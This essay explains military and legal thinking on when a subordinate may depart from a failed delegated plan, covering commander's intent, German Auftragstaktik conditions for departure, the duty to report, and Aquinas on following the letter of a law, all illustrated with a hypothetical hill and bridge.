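# Acting on a superior's intent when a delegated plan fails

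## What it means for a delegated plan to fail

A superior delegates by giving work to a subordinate, who carries it out on the superior's behalf. In law and economics they are usually called the principal and the agent. Superiors often hand over a plan along with the work, and plans run into circumstances that their makers did not expect. The subordinate may then have instructions that nobody can carry out, or that are easy to carry out but no longer do any good. Since the nineteenth century, armies have written doctrine on how a competent subordinate should act in this situation. Judges have had to rule on agents and trustees who faced it, and economists, philosophers and psychologists have studied parts of the problem.

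### Delegation, task, plan and purpose

In the broadest sense, a person delegates whenever she relies on somebody else's behaviour to complete her own plan, even if the other person doesn't know it. A cyclist who follows a bus through a gap in the traffic delegates to the driver in this sense. *What is Goal-Delegation*, published by IGI Global, also describes stronger forms, in which one person assigns part of her plan to another by authority, exchange or request, and the other accepts it. The stronger forms are the relevant ones here, because a bus driver who knows nothing of the cyclist's plan can hardly have a duty to rescue it. But as in the broad sense, what the subordinate does is one part of a larger plan that belongs to the superior.

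*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) defines a task as a pair x = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action produces. The paper is about software agents, but its definitions also fit people. It pairs the two because anyone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and anyone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that would produce it, even if the superior doesn't know which. The task is part of the superior's larger plan, whose own result, g′, is the superior's purpose in giving the task.

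The plan is whatever the superior specifies about α. In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call closed delegation, the plan is complete and the subordinate only executes it. In open delegation, the superior names the result and leaves the subordinate to find the action. Many instructions fall in between.

Military doctrine makes the division slightly differently. The U.S. Marine Corps's *Warfighting* splits a mission into a task, which is the action and sometimes its time and place, and an intent, which is the reason for the action. The U.S. Department of Defense's definition of *Mission* also joins the task to its purpose. So a Marine's "task" is mostly α, separate from the reason. The Marine Corps ranks the intent, which armies write into orders as "commander's intent", above the task, because a change in the situation can make the task obsolete while the reason for it lasts.

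The superior remains answerable for the outcome of a delegated plan, even if the plan fails. Under the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. Subordinates are accountable to the commander for how they use that authority, but the commander alone is accountable for the resulting actions. Superiors therefore have a direct interest in how their subordinates behave once a plan stops working.

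### The hill, the bridge and the ford

Suppose a battalion of several hundred soldiers has to withdraw across a river by a single bridge before a stronger enemy catches it. The battalion commander orders one of his companies, about a hundred soldiers under a captain, to hold a hill until dark so that the battalion can get across. The hill overlooks the road by which the commander expects the enemy to come. He also tells the captain to dig trenches along the crest and cover the road with machine guns.

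In the afternoon the captain sees the enemy column leave the road, move out of range of the hill and head for an unguarded ford upstream. A track leads from the ford to the bridge.

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's notation, α is digging in and defending, g is holding the hill until dark, and g′ is getting the battalion safely over the river. The plan is the trenches and the machine guns. Nothing has gone wrong with α or g. The company can hold the hill until dark without firing a shot, but the battalion may still lose the bridge it needs for g′.

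### Why no instruction covers every case

The battalion commander could have added a clause about the ford to the order, but it would not have helped if the enemy had brought boats or a truck had broken down on the bridge. The U.S. Army lists among the ordinary surprises of war an enemy who behaves differently than expected, a route that becomes impassable and units that use up their supplies at unexpected rates. It concludes that no plan can account for every possibility. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought that no plan of operations reached with any certainty past the first encounter with the enemy's main force, because each major encounter creates a new situation that becomes the basis for new measures. A commander who tried to plan for all of this in advance would need a new set of contingency plans for every way each encounter might end.

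Even a commander who had foreseen every case would need to know which one had occurred. The captain sees the column turn, but the battalion commander is down at the bridge and does not.

The best-known general argument on this point comes from economics. Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues against central economic planning on the grounds that no board of experts can collect knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes his living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half-empty. A central authority would have to receive such knowledge as statistics, which lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be the ones that matter. The planner therefore has to leave some decisions to the "man on the spot".

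Hayek added that the man on the spot cannot decide on his local knowledge alone, because he also needs enough information from elsewhere to fit his decision into the whole. He thought prices supply that information in a market, but a captain whose company is on a hill has no prices to guide him. The captain can see the column, but not whether the battalion commander has already sent another company to the ford, or how much of the battalion is still waiting to cross. The Marine Corps holds that a competent subordinate at the point of decision will naturally understand the true situation better than a distant senior. That seems right about what the captain can see, but much less obvious about what the rest of the battalion is doing.

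Falcone and Castelfranchi reach a similar conclusion about delegation in general. Superiors leave tasks open partly because they lack time or skill, but they would have to do so anyway, because some parts of a plan need local and up-to-date knowledge to succeed. In *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, they add that a subordinate who wants to be truly helpful must often go beyond the literal task.

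The situation can also change while an order is on its way. The U.S. Army's field regulations of 1905 warned against detailed instructions for this reason when an order would take long to arrive. An order can become outdated even over a very short distance. Clemens Spohn's *The Art of Command* (1907), an article from a German military journal that Tactical Notebook has published in English, describes a battalion commander who tells a captain to drive the skirmish line forward. The advance is possible when he gives the order, but then the enemy's fire grows heavier and the captain can get no farther.

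Radio has made messages faster to send, but sending them is only part of the delay. A superior still has to read the report among many others, make a decision and send back an answer. The Marine Corps says this process causes inaccuracy as well as delay. Good communications may even lengthen the queue of decisions if superiors use them to decide more things themselves. An essay in The American Interest cites the Vietnam War as an example of overcentralised command, in which President Johnson reportedly chose individual bombing targets.

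### Three kinds of failure

Spohn gives an example of an order that can fail in two ways. A company has to protect a battery of guns on a height called Windmill Hill. The battalion commander has noticed a piece of woodland 400 metres to the right and 300 metres forward, and he orders the company to occupy the grove and cover the battery. The grove might prove too dense to enter, or the guns might have gone into action farther forward or on some other spur. Spohn calls the order unsound in both cases. In the first, the company cannot occupy the grove, while in the second it can, but doing so leaves the guns unprotected.

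**The task cannot be done.** On the hill, this happens if the captain arrives to find an enemy battalion with tanks already dug in along the crest. Nothing the company can do leads to g. Other cases are less clear because the task can still be done, but only with heavy losses. Spohn also describes reserve companies in this position, which come under artillery fire at the exact spot where their orders have put them. Armies have written tests of departure to settle how bad things must get before a subordinate may leave such a spot.

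**The task can be done but no longer serves its purpose.** In the ford example, the company can still reach g, but g no longer leads to g′. Good luck can produce the same failure. If the battalion finishes crossing at three in the afternoon, the company still has orders to defend the hill until dark, even though holding it no longer protects anyone. This failure is harder to notice than an impossible task, because the company can carry on and a captain who looks only at his own task sees it going well. He also has to judge from partial evidence. The column's move toward the ford may be a feint to draw him off the hill.

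**The task is done early and the purpose is still unmet.** Suppose the enemy keeps to the road, but a storm slows the trucks at the bridge and brings darkness an hour sooner than the battalion commander expected. The company has held the hill until dark, as ordered, but half the battalion still has to cross. Achieving g was useful but not enough to achieve g′. The commander used "until dark" to stand for "until we are across", and darkness fell before the crossing was finished. Unlike in the ford case, where the captain is still bound by an order to do something useless, his order here has expired and he has no other.

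### Four responses

The captain who watches the column turn towards the ford has, broadly, four things he can do. (Refusing an unlawful order is a different question, since it turns on whether the superior may give the order at all.)

He can follow the order to the letter. The company then stays in its trenches until dark, and the column crosses the ford undisturbed. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this literal help, meaning that the subordinate adopts exactly what the superior delegated. It can appeal to a subordinate who worries about blame. Spohn observed that a captain who alters a precise order is, strictly speaking, disobedient from that moment, and that in peacetime his superior may take offence without asking for his reasons.

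He can stop and ask. He radios the battalion commander that the enemy has turned, recommends a move to the ford and waits for an answer. While he waits, the company stays on the hill, just as it would if he were following the plan to the letter. But as the U.S. Army points out, a commander who knows what a subordinate proposes can assess how the proposal would affect the rest of the force and start supporting actions.

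The captain can serve the same purpose by other means. The company leaves the hill, hurries to the ford and blocks it, and the captain reports the move when he can. This is a departure, an action that differs from the plan and that the subordinate takes without new orders. It comes close to what Falcone and Castelfranchi call critical help, in which the subordinate changes the action but still achieves its "relevant results". Which results are relevant depends on what the commander delegated. The captain has given up the delegated result if it was possession of the hill, but he is still pursuing it if it was a safe crossing.

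American paratroopers did something similar in Sicily on the night of 9–10 July 1943. They were to make two airborne assaults and form a buffer ahead of a seaborne landing, but winds of up to 40 knots blew the 3,400 men far from their drop zones. In the U.S. Army's account, small groups attacked whatever enemy forces were nearby, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks, and German reports exaggerated their numbers up to tenfold. The Army tells the story to encourage initiative and credits it to a popular military website, so it is better as an illustration of this response than as evidence of how often it works.

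Finally, he can pursue a different goal. With the column gone to the ford, the enemy's artillery stands almost unprotected behind the road, and the captain goes after the guns. He may do this for the battalion commander's sake, believing that the commander would prefer capturing the guns to an orderly withdrawal if he knew they could be captured. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this hyper-critical help: the subordinate takes up interests that the superior had not considered, and neither performs the delegated action nor fully achieves its result. The captain may instead have ambitions of his own, a possibility they leave out of their scheme. The essay in The American Interest gives two large-scale examples, the younger Helmuth von Moltke, who headed the German General Staff in 1914, and the Kwantung Army, Japan's force in Manchuria in the 1930s. In the essayist's view, both began to make their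 countries' foreign policy themselves, with disastrous results.

The same responses take other shapes when the enemy already holds the hill, or when darkness comes early.

| Response | Enemy already on the hill | Dark early, battalion still crossing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on by the letter | Attack the hill regardless | Leave the hill at dark |
| Stop and ask | Report the enemy on the crest and wait for orders | Report that it is dark and ask whether to stay |
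| Same purpose by other means | Block the road from farm buildings nearer the bridge | Stay until the battalion is across |
| Different goal | Slip past the hill to raid the enemy's supply trucks | Use the darkness to attack the enemy's camp |

In the storm, staying put goes beyond the order. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this by a separate name, overhelp, which means that the subordinate does more than the superior delegated without changing the superior's plan.

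They also expect every response except the literal one to cause friction, even between people who mean well. The friction usually passes quickly because the superior half expects the initiative and welcomes it. When it does not pass, the superior may think that the new action will not achieve what the subordinate believes it will, or that it disrupts other parts of the plan. The superior may also accept the action itself but object that the decision was not the subordinate's to make.

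## How an order states its purpose: commander's intent

The captain on the hill must know the battalion commander's purpose to serve it by other means. American commanders state that purpose in a short passage of the order called the commander's intent. This is part of mission command, in which superiors state the result they want and why, and leave the method to subordinates.

### From Jena to AirLand Battle

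The U.S. Army traces mission command to reforms Prussia began after Napoleon defeated its army at Jena in 1806. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, August von Gneisenau and later Moltke wanted a way to command large armies over wide battlefields, and concluded that commanders in the field should make more of their own decisions.

*Comprehension or Confusion* (Coleman, 1991) describes how Moltke used railways to disperse his forces. The troops moved faster and over a broader area, but he could no longer control them directly and had to find another way to guide them towards a common objective. In his 1869 instructions for the commanders of large units, Moltke advised them to order no more than was absolutely necessary. He thought a commander gains little by constantly intervening, because he takes on others' work and soon has more than he can do. In 1888 the German army put his ideas into its regulations.

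A short order is little help to a subordinate who doesn't know what it is for. In *Commander's Intent*, a history of the idea in American doctrine, Patterson quotes a maxim that subordinate headquarters must perceive the object of their orders, so that they can still attain it when conditions force them to act differently. The German name for this approach was *Auftragstaktik*. Coleman thinks the usual English translation, "mission-type control", oversimplifies the approach and makes it easier for armies to misapply. He quotes Carl Waegener, a German general of the Second World War, who considered *Auftragstaktik* "more akin to a habit of thoughts" than a method of arriving at orders.

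Patterson found commander's intent in Army doctrine as early as 1905, although many American officers thought it was a recent invention. In that year's Field Service Regulations, the second paragraph of an order was titled "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". American officers had studied German methods closely after General William T. Sherman toured Europe in 1871–72, and Eben Swift, who taught at Fort Leavenworth, adapted them. Soldiers already disagreed about how much a subordinate should know. German commanders feared that knowing too much about the overall plan would distract subordinates when it changed, or damage morale. Swift wrote in 1906 that no subordinate outside the commander's staff needed to know his future intentions.

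Ryan writes in *Initiative and Intent* that commander's intent "regained prominence" in 1982. According to Coleman, the Army's doctrine writers expected future battles to be so chaotic that centralised control would be difficult and sometimes impossible. At a conference in April 1981, senior generals decided to adapt *Auftragstaktik* for the next edition of the manual *Operations*, which appeared in August 1982 and introduced the doctrine of AirLand Battle. Moltke was one of their models, and *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (War on the Rocks, 2025) notes that generals such as William DePuy and Donn Starry also looked to the way German forces had fought outnumbered on the Eastern Front.

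### The definition and its parts

The U.S. Army takes its current definition of commander's intent from joint doctrine, which covers all the American services. Commander's intent is a clear and concise statement of an operation's purpose and the military end state the commander wants. It should help subordinates achieve the commander's desired results without further orders, even when events do not follow the plan. The definition appears in the 31 July 2019 edition of *Mission Command*, which replaced two 2012 manuals. The USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team (2026), which works on data for the Army's command in Europe and Africa, still listed that edition in an unofficial draft of March 2026.

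Commanders can choose their own format, but the Army suggests a purpose, key tasks and an end state.

The purpose should be broader than the reason already given in the mission statement, because that reason can be too close to the task. Suppose the captain knew only that he was holding the hill to keep the enemy off the road. If the column turned away towards the ford, the enemy would be off the road, and the captain might well think he had succeeded. A purpose as broad as winning the war would not help him either, because almost anything he did that afternoon could serve it.

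Key tasks are what the force as a whole must do to reach the end state, such as controlling a piece of ground or having some effect on the enemy. The commander doesn't assign them to a particular unit in this part of the order. Subordinates can fall back on them when the concept of operations, his account of how the units will work together, no longer fits the situation. The Army also wants him to give the purpose of each key task.

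The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants when the operation ends. He can describe it as the desired position of his force relative to the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population.

All of this should fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can easily remember. The Army wants the commander to prepare the paragraph himself and, if he can, deliver it in person, so that subordinates can ask at once what he means. The Army cites Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded the British Fourteenth Army in Burma in the Second World War. Slim had others write his operation orders but drafted the intention himself.

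### Nested purposes

The battalion commander also has a superior, and the battalion's crossing serves one of that superior's purposes. Under American doctrine, each commander's intent therefore has to fit within the intent of the commander two levels up. Ettore holds in *Commander's Intent Defined* that every Marine must know the intent at both levels. In the order format he describes, the higher unit's intent goes in the first paragraph and the issuing commander's own in the third. Ryan describes the same practice in the Army, where a battalion commander starts his analysis from the mission, concept and intent of the division, two levels above him.

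For the captain, the two levels are the battalion and the brigade. The battalion's safe crossing is g′ in Falcone and Castelfranchi's notation. Call the brigade's purpose g″. Suppose the brigade commander wants the battalion across by morning to help defend the far bank, and plans to attack back over the same bridge a week later.

Now suppose the whole battalion is across, the enemy is closing in on the bridge, and the captain has explosives. If he knows only g′, blowing up the bridge looks like a good way to protect the battalion. If he also knows g″, he can see that it would wreck the brigade's attack.

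The rule also helps if the captain is killed. Ettore thinks commander's intent is the most important thing for a young lieutenant to remember if he suddenly has to take over a company in a fast-changing fight. A lieutenant leading a platoon is two levels below the battalion commander, so he should already know what the battalion commander wants.

Knowing more purposes also has a risk. A captain who has heard about next week's attack might persuade himself that destroying the enemy's artillery today would help it, and leave the crossing unprotected. He would be pursuing g″ at the expense of g′, even though the brigade commander chose the crossing as a means to g″. The higher purpose can help him choose among ways of getting the battalion across, but it is a poor reason to give up the crossing.

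### The hill order, with and without its purpose

The battalion commander could have given the captain the task alone:

> B Company will occupy the hill and hold it until dark. Dig in along the crest and cover the road with machine guns.

Or he could have added his intent and a reason for the task:

> The brigade will defend the far bank from tomorrow morning and attack back over this bridge next week. My intent is to get the battalion across tonight, fit to join that defence. Until everyone has crossed, we must keep the bridge open and the enemy away from it. At the end I want the whole battalion on the far bank, the bridge standing and the enemy still on this side.
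>
> B Company will hold the hill until dark, to stop the enemy reaching the bridge by the road. Dig in along the crest and cover the road with machine guns.

Then the column turns towards the ford.

Under the first order, the captain has good grounds for staying in his trenches. He can also radio the battalion commander and ask, but he has little basis for recommending anything, because he doesn't know what the hill is for. The battalion commander might want it as an observation post for his artillery, or as the starting point of a counterattack at dawn. If the purpose was the counterattack and the captain moves to the ford, he has given up the hill his commander needed. He may still guess correctly, since he can see a battalion withdrawing over a single bridge. But he would be acting on a guess, and a raid on the enemy's guns might look just as good to him.

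Under the second order, staying put is much harder to defend. The captain can see that a column crossing at the ford would be on the wrong side of the river, with a track to the bridge in front of it. Blocking the ford is now a way of doing what the commander asked. If the captain radios first, he can propose the move and explain it in the commander's own terms. The raid on the guns is much less appealing, because capturing them would not keep the column away from the bridge.

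The second order also helps with the other failures. If a storm brings darkness early and half the battalion is still waiting to cross, the captain knows he should stay. If everyone else is across by three in the afternoon, he knows the hill has served its purpose.

He could not learn from any statement of purpose whether the column's move is a feint or whether another company is already at the ford. He also could not tell from the purpose alone whether he may leave before he gets an answer. The German army developed separate conditions for deciding that.

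### The dispute over method, key tasks and risk

American officers have never fully agreed on what an intent statement should contain. Under the definition that Ettore reports, the commander had to describe the end state and could add the purpose. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* (2001) cites a later Marine planning manual in which the purpose is essential and the method and end state are optional. The article recommends including all three and gives an example from an imaginary war. The purpose is to restore Blueland's border. The method is to pass through gaps in the enemy's line and concentrate on two named armoured brigades and two artillery regiments. In the end state, the enemy group is beaten and the force is on the border, ready to continue.

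The Army removed the method from the intent statement, and according to the *Military Decision Making Process Brief*, it belongs in the concept of operations. The Army also removed acceptable risk, which the commander now addresses in his planning guidance and in each possible course of action. The format remained disputed after the change. Krueger observed brigade staffs at an Army training centre and found, in *Commander's Intent and CCIR*, that there were defenders and opponents of both the newer format, with its end state and key tasks, and the old "purpose, method, endstate".

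Ettore points out that a short statement of intent is easier to send by radio and to recall under extreme stress. A long one can also hide the purpose. In *Commander's Intent*, Dotterer complains of company commanders who issue such lengthy guidance under the heading of intent that nobody can tell it from the concept of operations. He blames this for missions that units carried out inadequately, though commanders who write unclear intent statements may well have been unclear in other ways too.

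Including a method in the intent can also discourage initiative, because the method may become obsolete while the purpose still stands. If the battalion commander had written "by defending from the crest" into his intent, the captain might have concluded that the crest was part of what the commander wanted. The captain would then have had to disregard part of the intent to serve the rest.

In *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare*, Irion and Callison use historical examples to argue for brevity. Before the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Admiral Nelson told his captains that none of them could do very wrong by placing his ship alongside an enemy's. If they could not see his signals, they could engage as they saw fit. But Nelson had also taken time before the battle to make sure his captains understood his objectives. Slim, the article's other example, talked tirelessly to his troops about how each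 man's work contributed to the whole. A short statement was enough for these men because they had already heard much more from their commanders. This fits the advice in Marine Corps University's *The Cmdr's Intent* that the length of an intent statement should depend on how long the commander has worked with his subordinates and how much operational experience they share.

The case for more detail starts from what the subordinate needs. Ryan complains that the debate has focused on what the commander should supply. Because the statement is meant to guide initiative, he thinks it is more useful to ask what information initiative requires. He distinguishes intent, the broad aim of an operation, from intentions, the plan for achieving it, and thinks each is useful in different circumstances. A subordinate who knows only the aim may act energetically and still do harm, because he can't see how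 his actions affect people outside his own area. Coleman likewise thinks decentralised command depends on the subordinate accurately understanding both the purpose and the method.

Ryan's point would matter on the hill if the battalion's mortars were covering the ford until four o'clock. A captain who knew this detail of method could stay where he was until four and then move. Otherwise, he might abandon the hill for nothing or walk into the mortar fire.

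Both sides have a point, and the Army's arrangement addresses most of their concerns. The captain should learn about the mortars from the concept of operations, where he can treat them as part of the plan and not as something his commander wants for its own sake. The arrangement works less well when time is short. Ettore expects most hurried orders to reduce the intent to the end state, and such orders may not include much of a concept of operations either. Key tasks are a reasonable compromise, because a task such as "keep the bridge open" rules out many actions without specifying where troops must be positioned.

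Acceptable risk is harder to leave out. The captain has to decide whether to give up a strong position on evidence that may be a trick, and how many of his soldiers he may lose to protect the crossing. According to the Marine Corps Association article, a commander's guidance is for planners, while his intent is for both planners and those who carry out the plan. If Army guidance works the same way, a commander who mentions risk only in his guidance has told his staff but not the captain. He could fix this by adding one sentence to his intent, such as "I would rather lose the hill than the bridge", which gives the captain a priority without prescribing a method.

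### The backbrief

A commander can write a good intent statement and still be misunderstood. An author writing for the Australian Army Research Centre warns that mission command is more than telling people your intent and sending them off. One common check is the backbrief, in which the subordinate explains back to the superior what he has to do, why, and how he plans to do it.

Two letters from the American Civil War, which the U.S. Army reproduces in part, show something close to a backbrief. On 4 April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant wrote to Sherman that he wanted all parts of the army to work together. Sherman was to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources for war. Grant left the method to him but asked to see his plan as early as possible. In his reply on 10 April, Sherman repeated the task and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant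 or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. The Army's excerpt from Grant's letter does not mention this aim. Sherman had worked out how his campaign had to support the others, and Grant could now check whether he had it right.

A subordinate who only repeats the words of the order gives his superior much less to check. A captain who says "hold the hill until dark, to stop the enemy reaching the bridge by the road" shows the battalion commander only that he was listening. If he instead says "so once they're off the road, we're done", the commander can correct the misunderstanding before the company marches. The commander may also discover a mistake of his own. When the captain describes where every machine gun will point, the commander may notice that nobody is watching the ford.

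The backbrief is weakest on cases that neither man has thought of. If the ford is missing from both their maps, they can agree on every word and still have different ideas about what the captain should do when the column turns. The commander can learn something about the captain's priorities by asking a few "what if" questions, even if none of those events happens. Ryan recommends rehearsals and informal conversations for a similar reason, since they let a commander describe what he would want in a given situation. But the captain may give the answers he thinks his commander would like. The Army asks commanders to let subordinates disagree without fear of reproach, and a commander who doesn't allow this will mostly hear polite agreement in a backbrief.

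Even an honest backbrief shows only what the captain understood when he gave it. By late afternoon the battalion commander may have changed his mind about the crossing. Patterson describes Swift's remedy for this in the days before radio. The commander placed staff officers who knew his intentions at key points on the battlefield, and they issued new orders in his name as the situation changed.

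## Conditions for departing from an order

A captain who knows what his commander wants still has to decide whether he may leave the hill without an answer. German officers have faced this decision since the nineteenth century, and *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015) traces their views on when an officer may depart from an order. German army doctrine doesn't define initiative or fully list the cases that call for it, so Sonnenberger, a lieutenant colonel in that army, classified it into three forms himself.

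### Three forms of initiative

Mission command ordinarily lets every subordinate choose his method. He needs no special conditions for this because he stays within the mission. If the battalion commander had told the captain only to hold the hill until dark, the captain could have defended it from the crest or from the slope behind it. Sonnenberger notes that German orders tend to give each unit very few tasks and a single purpose, while American orders are more prescriptive. The more a commander specifies, the more likely a change of method is to depart from the order. The battalion commander did specify the crest, so a captain who digs in on the slope has, strictly speaking, departed from the plan, though few commanders would mind.

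A subordinate can also abandon the mission itself while keeping to his superior's intent. German doctrine allows this when the situation has fundamentally changed (*grundlegende Lageänderung*). Moving the company from the hill to the ford would be such a departure.

Some departures go beyond the intent as well as the order, and the subordinate must then rely on his own professional judgement alone. According to Sonnenberger, this may happen when an opportunity appears that the superior could not have imagined when he wrote his intent, or when further fighting would cause losses out of all proportion to what it achieves or leave the unit unable to fight as an organised body. Suppose the enemy's artillery is destroying the captain's company while the last two trucks wait to cross the bridge. The commander wanted the whole battalion across, so his intent covers the trucks, but getting them across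 would not justify losing a hundred soldiers.

German doctrine does not codify departures that go beyond the superior's intent. Sonnenberger considers them a logical extension of the condition that the situation has fundamentally changed, and he still expects the matter to be urgent and the superior to be out of reach. *Truppenführung*, the German field manual of 1933, partly covered the case of heavy losses. It allowed the commander on the spot to break off an engagement if continuing it might not succeed, or if he could avoid defeat in no other way. Doctrine offers less support to a subordinate who sees a great opportunity.

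The intent may also rest on a mistake. An essay in Wavell Room, a British forum for military writing, raises this problem with the British Army's principle that a subordinate has an absolute responsibility to act to achieve his superior's intent. It grants that the higher commander should usually have the greater insight. That is a good reason to keep departures from the intent itself rare, but it doesn't help a captain who can see that his commander has misunderstood the situation.

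### When the situation has fundamentally changed

A subordinate must meet several conditions to depart from an order while staying within the superior's intent. First, the circumstances or assumptions on which the superior based the mission must no longer hold. The battalion commander assumed the enemy would be on the road, which is no longer true once the column leaves it for the ford. Rain or heavier shelling would make the hill harder to hold, but the reason for holding it would remain.

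Slightly East of New's *Auftragstaktik for Whole Foods* quotes a passage in which the American strategist John Boyd compares a mission to a contract. Once superior and subordinate have agreed on what the subordinate can achieve with his resources in the existing situation, the superior can expect him to do it. The comparison helps explain why a fundamental change in the situation matters. The captain agreed to hold a hill in front of an enemy on the road, and that agreement did not cover an enemy at the ford.

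Sonnenberger tests for such a change by asking whether the commander would have given the same mission if he had known how the situation would develop. In the hill example, he would almost certainly have sent the company to the ford instead.

The captain has to work out what his commander would have done with better information. He may think the hill was a poor choice from the start, but that doesn't bear on the question. He also has to consider what the commander already knew. If the commander saw the ford on his map and told the mortars to cover it, he had already planned for the column's turn when he gave the mission.

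The situation must also require rapid action. Suppose the column will reach the ford in an hour. The company needs forty minutes to march there and ten to take up positions, so the captain has ten minutes to decide. If the march took only fifteen minutes, he would have thirty-five.

Next, the captain must be unable to get a decision from his superior in time. Sonnenberger counts a lack of time as well as a broken connection, so the captain can meet this condition even if his radio works. If the battalion commander takes his usual twenty-five minutes to answer, he will be fifteen minutes too late. The captain should still send the message before he leaves. If the commander replies within the ten minutes and tells him to stay, the captain has his decision and can no longer justify the move by saying he couldn't get one.

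A subordinate in that position can still object. In November 1941 Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, who commanded the German Army Group South, wanted to pull back from Rostov-on-Don because a Soviet counterattack threatened his overextended lines. Hitler refused. Rundstedt replied that he could not carry out the order, but he left the final decision to Hitler by asking him to change it or dismiss him. Hitler dismissed him but then had to accept the withdrawal.

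A subordinate who gives up his mission must still follow his superior's intent. For example, a captain ordered to hold a hill to keep the enemy away from a bridge may leave the hill only for that same purpose. He must also report his departure from the order as soon as he can and answer for it.

Small changes to the story remove one condition at a time.

| What is different | Which condition fails | What the captain should do |
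| --- | --- | --- |
| A few scout cars head for the ford, but the column stays on the road | The mission's assumptions still hold | Stay and report the cars |
| The column halts and needs three hours to make the ford passable | The matter is not urgent | Report, propose the move and wait |
| The battalion commander answers at once that another company is at the ford | The captain can reach his superior | Follow the answer |
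| The captain wants to raid the enemy's guns instead of blocking the ford | The new action leaves the intent | Leave the guns alone |

The conditions also lead to different answers when the hill order fails in other ways. If the captain finds the enemy dug in along the crest and comes under fire, he can meet all the conditions and may block the road from somewhere nearer the bridge. If the whole battalion is across by three in the afternoon, the assumptions behind his mission no longer hold, but nothing is urgent. Waiting on the hill does little harm, even if it is pointless, so he should ask before he leaves unless the enemy is about to cut him off. If darkness comes early, the conditions don't apply, because his order has expired and he has no mission to depart from.

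### The duty to report

*Truppenführung* required anyone who changed a mission or failed to carry it out to report this, and made him solely responsible for the results. The German manual of 1921 had not included the duty to report, and Sonnenberger connects its addition with the spread of radio, which had made such reports easier to send.

A useful report would contain what the captain saw, what he is doing about it and what he is no longer doing. The battalion commander otherwise believes that he still has a company on the hill, and he may send a supply truck up there or rely on it to watch the road. The report also gives him a chance to overrule the captain, who may still be able to turn around. (The companies on either side need to hear of the move too.)

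In France in May 1940, General Ewald von Kleist ordered General Heinz Guderian to halt his corps so that the infantry could catch up. Guderian ignored the order. When Kleist confronted him two days later, Guderian asked to be relieved. Kleist agreed, but Guderian was back in command within hours. His new orders were to leave his command post where it was and send forward only strong reconnaissance forces. He went forward himself and directed the advance through a cable to the command post, so that German signals intelligence would not pick up his orders. His attack was a great success, but his superiors could not correct his movements because they did not know about them.

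Sole responsibility is a heavier burden than American doctrine puts on a subordinate, since the U.S. Army holds the commander accountable for what his subordinates do with delegated authority. A German captain might have thought it safest to stay where he was. The 1933 manual addressed this risk by stating that for every soldier, from the highest leader to the youngest, failing to act was a graver fault than choosing the wrong action. It also warned against arrogance and arbitrariness. The 1906 regulations had contained a similar warning, but the 1921 manual did not clearly mention the danger.

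### Whether to ask first

British officers learn to look for changes in the situation as part of their planning. *The Three Step Estimate* (Arthur, 2014) describes a quick method for units of about battalion size and smaller. The commander writes down his superior's plan and his own part in it. He lists his stated and implied tasks, then what he is free to do and what constrains him. Last, he asks whether anything has changed since his superior gave the orders and, if so, considers the consequences.

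The British question is broader than the German one, because even a delayed truck counts as a change, though nobody would abandon a mission over it. An officer can ask the British question every time he plans, to prompt further thought. He asks the German question when he suspects that his mission has lost its basis, and the answer helps him decide whether he may abandon it. A captain could sensibly use both, starting with the British one.

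APM's *Understanding your project mission*, which adapts British military planning for project managers, has another version that looks ahead. It includes the question of how the situation might change and how that might affect the person with the mission. A captain who had considered this before he marched might have noticed the ford and raised it with the battalion commander, who might have told him to move there if the column left the road. The afternoon's move would then be part of his orders and need no special justification.

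British doctrine has given subordinates more freedom than German doctrine to act without permission. Under a since-withdrawn edition of the British Army's *Land Operations*, subordinates whose situation changes must quickly adapt their plans or actions to achieve the intent "without asking for permission". They need not first establish that their superior is out of reach. The superior should support their decision unless it is unsuitable. The Army considers quick action generally less risky than waiting to learn more. Subordinates must still respect the stated and implied constraints in their orders and stay within their authority.

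The British Army's principles of mission command still include freedom of action and the responsibility to achieve the superior's intent, according to the Centre for Army Leadership's *Mission Command and Leadership on Operations Since 1991*. Australia, which adopted mission command in the 1990s, applies it within the legal duty to follow lawful orders, according to The Forge's *Mission Command Unfinished Business*.

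The two approaches differ most on the hill when the column is slow and the radio works. A German captain should ask and wait, while a British captain could leave at once. The German condition seems better here because the battalion commander may know that another company is already at the ford, and the captain loses nothing by asking. When the column is fast, both captains may leave at once, and both should tell their commander.

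In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas set out a condition much like the German one. In the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, question 96, article 6), he asks whether a person subject to a law may depart from its letter. His example is a besieged city with a law that the gates must stay shut. The law usually protects the city, but if the enemy chases some of the citizens defending it to the gates, keeping those citizens out would do the city great harm. The guards should then open the gates, against the letter of the law, to preserve the common good that the lawgiver intended.

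Aquinas limits this permission to cases of sudden danger. If following the letter of the law brings no sudden danger that needs an immediate remedy, ordinary people may not decide for themselves what is useful to the city. Only those in authority may decide that and grant exemptions. If the danger is too sudden to allow time to consult them, the necessity itself exempts people from the law. Judges later used similar reasoning about agents who had to act in an emergency before they could get instructions.

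He also deals with doubt, which Sonnenberger's conditions leave to the commander's judgement. The person at the gate may act on the lawgiver's intention when the harm is so plain that the lawgiver evidently could not have wanted it. If the matter is doubtful, he should either follow the letter or consult those in power. Under this rule, a captain who sees the whole column heading for the ford could leave the hill. One who suspects a feint would have to stay, and might lose the bridge as a result. The rule is less suited to a battlefield than to a city gate, because an enemy who wants to deceive the captain will try to leave him in doubt.

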